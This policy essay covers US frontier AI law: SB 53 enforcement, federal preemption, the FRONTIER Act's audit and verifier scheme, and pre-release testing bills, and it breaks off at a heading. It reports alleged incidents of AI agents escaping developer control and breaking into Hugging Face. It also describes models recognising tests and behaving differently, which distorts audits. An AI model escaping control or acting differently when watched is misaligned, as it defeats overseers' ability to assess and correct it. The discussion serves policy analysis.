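SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with a record so far, and that record is limited. Companies publish their plans on their own websites rather than in a central register, so California has no official list of who has complied. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies have filed until the Office of Emergency Services produces anonymised totals, which it must do from January 1, 2027. There is not yet a systematic study of how well the published plans meet the law.

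The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not applied the extra protections that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI said those protections were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that ability, since a less advanced predecessor already led tests of autonomous work, Fortune (2026) reported. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

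The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but the case would be hard to win. A company that writes its own rule can leave it ambiguous and later choose the reading that suits it. The ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took much stronger action over Hugging Face. He announced a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. It also says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 required OpenAI to report such an episode as a loss of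 control only if it caused death or injury.

The complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the main remedy in SB 53 is a fine, while nuisance law lets a court order a company to end a danger. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. The allegations remain unproven.

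CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the attorney general still lacked the information needed to investigate the most serious AI incident in the state after a year of transparency law. Bonta's office had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Such staff could make better use of what companies hand over, but they would still need a court to compel a reluctant company to hand over more.

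Newsom has moved back towards the approach of SB 1047, which he vetoed. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. A governor's order, like a president's, mainly directs government agencies, so binding standards for companies would need a basis in existing state law or a new statute. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to pursue the standards.

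## Should a federal law override the states?

California can adopt mandatory standards only if Congress leaves it free to do so. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. The first attempt included no federal rules to replace the state ones, while later attempts would replace state duties with federal ones. Supporters want a single set of national rules. Opponents fear that Congress would override the country's only frontier safety laws and then let the replacement go out of date.

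### One incident under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied its model's weights. State law gives it 24 hours to report the theft, and federal law gives it 72.

| | Report to the state | Report to the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | By 9 a.m. on Tuesday | By 9 a.m. on Thursday |
| Federal ceiling | Not required | By 9 a.m. on Thursday |

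If the federal law were a floor, the developer would probably send one report to both offices on Tuesday, so the strictest state would in practice set the national deadline. If it were a ceiling, the developer could wait until Thursday, and the state could not fine it for waiting.

Both kinds of federal law raise the standard in a state with weaker rules. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, so a 72-hour federal deadline of either kind would shorten that by 12 days. The choice between the two kinds matters only where a state has stricter rules than Congress, or may later want them. If Congress said nothing about state law, the federal law would usually act like a floor, because a company that can obey both laws must do so. Courts would set the state law aside only if obeying both were impossible or the state law obstructed the federal law's purpose.

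### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium covered laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted those that made AI easier to adopt. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the House and Senate versions would block frontier safety bills such as New York's RAISE Act and reach far beyond them. Hung (2026) asks what would have happened to a Portland ordinance on facial recognition, which has nothing to do with frontier models.

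Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then tried to shorten it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the plan, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to preemption, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

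### The order of December 11, 2025

After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal funding. Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state rules.

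The order barred the advisers from proposing that Congress override state laws on child safety, data centres or the government's own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposals, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado over the state's law on discrimination by automated systems. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. The pressure may have worked in Colorado, but it did not deter states from regulating frontier models. New York enacted its RAISE amendments in March, and Illinois its own law in July.

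The order also directed the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade excessively, even when Congress has passed no law. Customers in every state use frontier models trained in a single state, so one state's rule about training affects the whole country.

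The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law, since it treats local and outside companies alike and many of the developers it covers are Californian. A challenger would have a better case if two states imposed duties that no company could meet at the same time.

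In March 2026, Trump's advisers recommended to Congress that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers when other people use their models to break the law. They also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so their plan would have displaced the state frontier laws without making anyone responsible for replacing them.

### The three-year clause

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered the states more in June. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have created federal duties modelled on the state frontier laws. In exchange, Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced their general laws and their rules on how companies offer and use AI after release,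 and injured people could still have sued under state common law.

The clause covered all AI models, including small ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office acknowledged the clause would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It is also not always clear where development ends. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that a state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public. But if complying meant retraining the model, a court might have to decide whether the state law regulated development.

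The draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents, a weaker requirement than the 72 hours set by New York and Illinois. But it was stronger than some state laws in counting incidents that had harmed no one, so developers would have reported more incidents.

The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Unless Congress acted, state laws would have become enforceable again just as the federal duties lapsed. That would have prevented a bad ceiling from becoming permanent but left developers unsure which rules to prepare for.

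Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Some conservatives objected on different grounds. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

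Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. Their announcement, archived by Capitol Releases, still listed preventing "a patchwork of state regulations" as an aim. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set terms for their own purchases, and apply general laws.

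According to the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the preemption. The group also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

This bill would give the public much more in return than the moratorium. Developers would have 72 hours to report most incidents, as in New York and Illinois, and would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety plans, which could fix the biggest weakness of the state laws, which let each company choose its own standard. State attorneys general could receive the incident reports and sue developers who broke the federal rules, but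 a state's case would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

The effect of a federal law would depend heavily on who writes the minimum requirements. A demanding official could make every developer take stronger safety measures than any state now requires, but a lenient one could approve vague plans, and states could not make up for it by demanding more detailed disclosures.

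The wording of Section 9 also creates several problems:

- The bill does not define "new". If it means duties that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53 survives. If it means duties beyond the federal ones, the stricter parts of existing state laws fall. Developers would probably ask a court to decide.
- Section 9 protects developers of AI models of any size, but the bill's duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a smaller model became dangerous, a state could not require new disclosures about its catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Department could not lower the threshold to cover it.
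- Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. On the broader reading of "new", parts of state law could fall months before anything replaced them.
- Section 9 never expires, unlike the clause in the June draft.

The clause may also leave states more power than its sponsors intended. The three areas do not obviously cover a ban on releasing an unsafe model, such as the one in California's failed SB 1047. A state might therefore be able to ban an unsafe release but not require the developer to report how it judged the model safe. A court could still strike down such a ban if it found that the ban obstructed the federal scheme.

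### The November plans

The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The September Senate draft, with its duty of care and blocking power, would also override state AI laws, Stan reported. Trahan took the opposite approach in November with a revised bill that does not preempt stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues reported. Its rules would be a minimum, so a state could require reports within 24 hours even if the federal deadline stayed at 72 hours, and could cover smaller developers that the federal law left out.

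A floor removes most of the problems with Section 9, but it may be harder to enact. The administration and much of the industry wanted preemption from a federal law, and Trump could still veto a bill from the new Democratic Congress. Republicans such as Roy, who oppose preemption, might prefer a floor, though they may not want new federal duties either.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced another proposal on November 19. Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican. Their outline is not yet a bill, and Section 9 shows how much the effect on states can depend on one undefined word.

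### How much of a patchwork is there?

The patchwork of state frontier safety laws is small so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing "the same core regulatory template". A developer can write one safety plan for all three states, but it must register in two of them, hire an auditor for Illinois and send incident reports to several offices. None of these duties conflict, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours everywhere also satisfies California's 15-day rule.

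The extra cost is mostly staff time. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which spends $8 million a year on compliance, had to spend another $800,000 for each additional state. Complying with similar laws in three states would cost it $9.6 million a year, and in all 50 states about $47 million. The 50-state total is roughly 0.9% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but over 9% for one that takes in $500 million. Similar laws in all 50 states would therefore seriously burden a developer just above the threshold, though laws in three states do not.

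States can also cut the duplication themselves. SB 53 lets California accept an incident report made under a federal rule that is roughly as strict as its own or stricter, so one report could satisfy both governments. Congress could require states to accept a common form and still let them ask for more.

The complaint is stronger for AI law as a whole, because states have passed quite different rules on chatbots, hiring, watermarks and training data. Those differences are a poor reason to preempt frontier safety laws, which differ least. Frontier laws could still diverge, since New York's new office can demand further reports and California may adopt mandatory standards that other states do not copy. If two states ever required conflicting safety measures, Congress would have a much better reason to impose a ceiling.

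### Who should decide for the whole country?

The democratic argument for a ceiling is more persuasive. If California sets the terms on which every American can use a frontier model, people in Ohio are bound by a policy made by legislators they did not elect. Frontier AI also affects national defence and relations with China, which are federal responsibilities. State legislators accept the value of uniform rules within their own borders. Illinois lets only the state government regulate AI, and SB 53 blocks new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

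But this argument supports a decision by Congress, which Congress has not yet made. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a "de facto national framework" emerging from the states. On the day Trump signed the December order, Trahan (2025) said that state legislatures had "repeatedly outpaced Congress in regulating digital platforms". The moratorium would have blocked state AI regulation for a decade without putting a national policy in its place or giving people in Ohio any more say over frontier AI.

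The FRONTIER Act would give them a national policy, so the democratic argument for its original ceiling is much better. The remaining danger is that Congress passes one law and then ignores the subject for years. At the current pace of AI progress, a reporting rule that seems sensible in 2027 may miss the most important incidents of 2029, and under a permanent ceiling no state could correct it. Restoring the June draft's expiry date to Section 9, while keeping the federal duties in force, would give Congress a reason to update the law, because states could go further if it did nothing.

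## How would mandatory independent audits work?

An audit rule requires someone other than the developer to look for problems, while a reporting rule relies on the developer to notice them and describe them honestly. Of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires audits. Virginia has passed a law about independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses to assess a developer's safety practices, but DLA Piper notes that the law imposes no requirements.

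The most detailed federal plan is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session on the bill in September, Kelley reported. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, but its text still matters because Trahan is revising it for another attempt.

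### Which companies the bill covers

Any company that trains, or starts to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold has some duties under the bill. It has more if it passes both the revenue and spending tests for a higher tier. The tests are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending for "large" developers, and $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending for "very large" ones. The bill also counts the revenue and spending of a company's affiliates, so a company could not avoid a higher tier by moving its research into a subsidiary.

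Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model. Larkspur is a research laboratory with almost no products, Tidewater makes programming tools, and Summit runs a popular chatbot.

| Company | Revenue, past 36 months | AI spending, past 36 months | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | $30 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Transparency report with each release; incident reports |
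| Tidewater | $2 billion | $6 billion | Large | The same, plus a published safety plan, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Summit | $95 billion | $80 billion | Very large | All of these, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

Larkspur has spent three times the threshold for a large developer, yet it needs no safety plan and no auditor because it earns too little. If it never released its model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either. The same would be true of a laboratory that used its best model only to build better ones, which is the kind of work that worries many supporters of strict rules. The Commerce Department could not fix this by rule, because it may only raise the thresholds.

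### Counting operations or counting companies

Some specialists would rather regulate companies than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested applying rules to companies based on a measure such as their total spending on AI research. They argued that much of the danger depends on how a company guards its model weights and uses its models internally, and that those practices apply to everything it builds.

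The choice matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. This can transfer much of the larger model's ability while using a fraction of the computing power. Suppose Summit trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils it into another with 10^25. A rule for the whole company would cover both models, but under a rule for each model the second would fall below the threshold. Summit would then probably not have to produce a transparency report when releasing the second model, even if it were nearly as capable as the first.

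But a spending rule misses a small team that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous, and it covers a manufacturer that spends billions on warehouse robots. The FRONTIER Act counts a company's spending only if the company also passes the computing test, so the upper tiers miss any company that either test would miss. Congress could instead cover a company that passes *either* a computing test or a spending test. That would cover Larkspur. It would also create some pointless paperwork for the robot maker, which a regulator could excuse case by case.

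### The compliance audit

Under the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety plan, much as the state laws require. It would also have to hire an outside firm every year to check whether it had followed the plan.

The auditor would have access to whatever records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. To protect secrets, the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would publish a summary and a copy with sensitive passages removed.

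A compliance audit is good for catching broken promises. An auditor with inside access could help settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a watchdog group and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI's own framework required. But the auditor checks only whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan is strong enough. If Tidewater promised to spend one afternoon testing each model's hacking ability, the auditor would only confirm that it had done so. Tidewater would have to do better only if its plan fell short of the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for safety plans.

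Auditors also need records to inspect. In accounting, companies record transactions as they happen, and auditors later test those records against bank statements and invoices. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to keep audit reports for years, but its audit provisions do not specify which everyday safety decisions companies must record.

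### The licensed verifier

Very large developers such as Summit would face a stricter audit. An IVO would judge whether the safety plan was good enough and how the company monitored risks and fixed the problems it found. The audit would also cover models that only Summit's staff used.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would then need continuing access to Summit's unredacted records, staff and systems, and it would report at least every six months. If it sent a report on March 1, the cycle would run as follows:

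1. On March 1 the government and Summit receive the report at the same time, which makes it harder for Summit to soften the findings first.
2. By March 15 Summit tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended fix.
3. By March 22 the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By March 31 Summit sends the government the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

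If the IVO concluded between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to warn the government. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

The bill gives officials limited power to enforce the second step. It would fine Summit for refusing access, missing a deadline or lying in its response, but its list of punishable violations does not include rejecting a recommended fix. Summit could answer that it planned to do nothing. The IVO would call that inadequate and officials would read its opinion, but they would have no clear power to order the fix unless the danger was imminent. Commerce might be able to partly solve this problem, because the bill requires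 it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. However, the bill doesn't specify who must take the action or what happens if they refuse.

The bill also sets no fixed start date for audits. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of Commerce first licensing one with capacity to take on work. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence. If a president signed the bill in July 2027 and Commerce issued the first licence a year later, Summit could wait until July 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first regular report might not arrive until the end of that year.

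### Incidents between audits

The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would apply to every frontier developer, including Larkspur. The break-in at Hugging Face would very likely count as a loss of control. But the 72 hours would start only when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. OpenAI was slow to discover that its models were responsible, so it could have reported the break-in more than 72 hours after it happened without breaking the rule. An IVO would be the natural body to ask why OpenAI took so long to find out.

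Employees could help auditors find such problems if they felt safe talking. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of any federal law on AI, but the July bill dropped that protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that staff could still report incidents through the confidential channel open to the public, but would have no new protection against being fired for it. Dropping the protection seems like a mistake, since auditors will learn less from employees who are afraid to talk.

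### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The IVO would judge all of this by whether the safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This standard permits more risk than it may appear to. The $70 million safeguard described earlier was worth buying because it removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm. But if the model will bring $10 billion of benefits, it passes without the safeguard, because the expected harm is only $100 million, so the developer doesn't have to buy it. The model would pass even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 20, because the expected harm would then be $5 billion, half the benefits.

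The bill compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, so it can allow a very useful model to be very dangerous, even when a cheap precaution would remove most of the danger. The bill also doesn't say whether to count only what the new model adds. If last year's model already provides $9 billion of the $10 billion benefit, the new one adds only $1 billion, and by that measure it would clearly fail at a 1-in-20 risk. A better test would require every precaution that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

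No auditor could put reliable numbers into either test, so the result would depend on the auditor's judgement. An IVO that read "adequate to ensure" strictly might refuse to approve any model whose risk it could not bound, while a lenient one might accept the developer's optimistic forecast of the benefits.

### A fine of ten minutes' revenue

Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would be about 0.7% of its revenue. If Summit broke one rule for a whole year, the maximum fine would be $365 million, less than three days' revenue. The same fine would be severe for Tidewater. If its latest annual revenue were $730 million, it could lose half of the $2 million it takes in each day.

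Several violations would multiply the fine, and the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. Even Summit would probably fear a court order more than the fine. Congress could make the fine itself a deterrent by setting it as a share of revenue.

### Where the idea of private regulators comes from

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody else. In their scheme, government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. Government withdraws the licence of any regulator that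 fails to achieve the outcome.

The FRONTIER Act applies a version of this to the largest developers. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes that the verifiers would compete. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

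Private regulators may well be more agile than government, which would address much of the worry about outdated rules. An independent verification organization (IVO) could change its tests in a week. But competition pushes regulators towards better work only if government can see which ones are doing well. If private regulators oversaw self-driving cars, officials could count crashes and close the regulators with the worst records. AI catastrophes are too rare to compare IVOs this way. A careless IVO and an excellent one could both go ten years without a disaster, while the careless one would be cheaper and more pleasant for AI companies to deal with.

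The bill is meant to correct for this by letting Commerce cancel a licence when a verifier's methods become obsolete or when models it has approved turn out to be too risky. Commerce would need its own experts to recognise either problem. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, with powers to hire specialists at higher pay. The July bill gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce, but gives that office no comparable budget or hiring powers.

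### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator, such as a METR researcher at Anthropic, can read internal discussions, follow an experiment while it runs and ask engineers what went wrong. An IVO might work the same way, but its legal position would be different. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, while an IVO would hold a licence, have a right of access that the developer could not withdraw, and have to report to the government.

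Daily access might have helped in the Hugging Face case. A yearly auditor might have found OpenAI's June 27 monitoring alert months after the break-in. An evaluator on site every day could have objected when staff let the test continue, but only if someone had shown the evaluator the alert or given them access to the monitoring tool.

Evaluators who work inside a company can still miss serious problems, however. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders lost about $6 billion on complicated bets that the examiners had not understood in time. Embedded evaluators depend on the company's employees to tell them what matters, and may come to see problems as those employees do. They need an outside employer that rotates them between postings and reads their reports sceptically.

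### Who pays the auditor

Under the July bill, a very large developer would choose its own IVO and, presumably, pay it. Companies have long chosen and paid their financial auditors in the same way. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

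Enron supplied less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen. An independent verification organization (IVO) with three clients might depend on each for a third of its income. Because there may be only a handful of very large developers in the country, an IVO that offends a client may not be able to replace it as an accounting firm could, and may have to dismiss staff.

After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. The board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on some important point. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Auditors still often fall short, despite detailed standards and a century of practice. The board deliberately picks riskier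 audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, so these figures don't measure how many companies' accounts are wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Accountants, by contrast, can sometimes be sued by people harmed by their negligence. Without some protection, no small organisation would accept the risk of assessing a company like Summit. But this immunity is so broad that an IVO that was merely careless would have little to fear except losing its licence.

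Finding enough qualified assessors could also be difficult. If five very large developers each needed 20 full-time assessors, the country would need 100 people who understood frontier models, could investigate a company and were willing to turn down the salaries that developers pay. Many of those people have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope to join one. A strict independence rule would exclude some of the best candidates, while a loose one would fill the IVOs with people who expect to return to the industry. If a shortage left two or three IVOs to assess every leading developer, one flawed method could affect all the assessments, much as the same kind of mistake recurred in Irregular's tests for three developers.

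### Tests that models recognise

Unlike a financial auditor counting cash, an AI auditor has to estimate what a model might do in situations nobody has tried, and the methods for this are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a limited inspection that relies heavily on information from the company, and the highest would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper treats the highest levels as something the field still has to learn how to provide, so any audit required by law this year will be fairly basic. Brundage's institute, AVERI, is among the bill's supporters listed in *What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

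Audit results may also be misleading if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random sample from each group, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this than the early 2025 models in the study.

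Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which can distort an audit's results. In its September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing the internal patterns that the model used to represent a situation as fake. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An auditor who saw only the ordinary results would have thought the model slightly safer than it was. The size of this error is unknown for newer models and may vary by type of danger.

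This is a strong argument against a system in which an auditor runs a standard set of tests and issues a certificate. It is a weaker one against auditors with deep access, who can read logs of what models did in real work, examine how the models were trained and repeat Anthropic's experiment on their internal patterns. These auditors can also check the company's precautions, such as whether a test environment has an open internet connection, and the results of those checks don't depend on whether the model knows it is being tested.

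### Trahan's November changes

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. To address several of these weaknesses, the update revises the rules on evaluators' access, gives the government a role in assigning evaluators to developers, and provides for orders to correct the problems evaluators find.

The best evidence is for assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system, in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would re-measure some of their results. These auditors were 80% less likely to report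 falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so no one can tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Re-measuring may account for much of it, and smoke is easier to re-measure than the chance of a catastrophe. Still, a developer that cannot pick its evaluator cannot choose a lenient one. If government assigned the evaluators but each developer still negotiated the fee, evaluators would remain under some pressure to be lenient, so it would be safer to pay them from a central fund financed by a levy on developers.

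Corrective orders would close a gap in the July bill, under which Summit could decline to make a recommended fix. They would also make the evaluator's advice close to regulation. The benefit test would then matter more, because an official who can order repairs needs a standard for deciding which ones are worth making. A hostile administration could also assign an unfriendly evaluator and then use the report to justify ordering expensive changes. Choosing at random among licensed evaluators would limit the risk of a biased assignment, and developers could challenge unreasonable orders if they had the right to a quick appeal on a written record.

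## Should the government test models before release and be able to block them?

An auditor who finds a model dangerous can only report it. Stopping the model takes legal authority, and proposals in Congress would give the government three powers. Early access would let officials test a model before its public release but not block it. Emergency orders would let them suspend a model they show to be dangerous. Prior approval would bar a developer from releasing a model until officials accept that it is safe enough.

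### Who has to prove what

Suppose government testers suspect that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but their results are inconclusive.

| Power | Who must prove what | What happens to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Nobody has to prove anything; the developer only has to hand over the model | The developer decides |
| Emergency order | The government must show that the model is dangerous | It goes on sale |
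| Prior approval | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | It stays off the market |

Test results for frontier models are often inconclusive, so who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how the safety standard is worded. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* calls for licensing the most advanced systems and requiring developers to prove that a system is suitable for release. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. Most of the other proposals are milder, and several combine two of the powers.

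### The review office of 2024

In December 2024 two Republican senators, two Democrats and an independent, led by Mitt Romney of Utah, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), covered general-purpose models above the usual 10^26 operations. A release would have worked like this:

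1. The office designs a test of whether a model makes a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack easier.
2. The developer runs the test and sends in the results with a notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If the office decides that the developer has not done enough to reduce those risks, it may ban the release, and it must explain why.
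5. The developer may ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary, who has another 90 days.

A developer that lost its first review, asked for a second and then appealed could have waited about nine months. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

The bill did not require full prior approval. The office could ban a model only after finding it dangerous, and no clause expressly required the developer to wait during a review, though the secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

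The test also compared what people could do with the model against what they could do with no frontier model at all. A new model that was no more dangerous than last year's could therefore have failed, even though blocking it would have protected nobody. The office could require tests only for the five dangers on its list, which did not include a model's tendency to escape its developer's control.

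Congress ended two weeks after the senators introduced the bill, and it lapsed.

### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department is a plausible choice because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and employ scientists with security clearances.

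The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and a developer that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Most frontier bills set only a maximum penalty. Developers appear to need only to take part in the programme before release, not pass its tests. If so, the bill would give officials compulsory early access to models, but they would need another law to act on any serious danger they found. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and it has not moved since.

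### Amodei's aviation model

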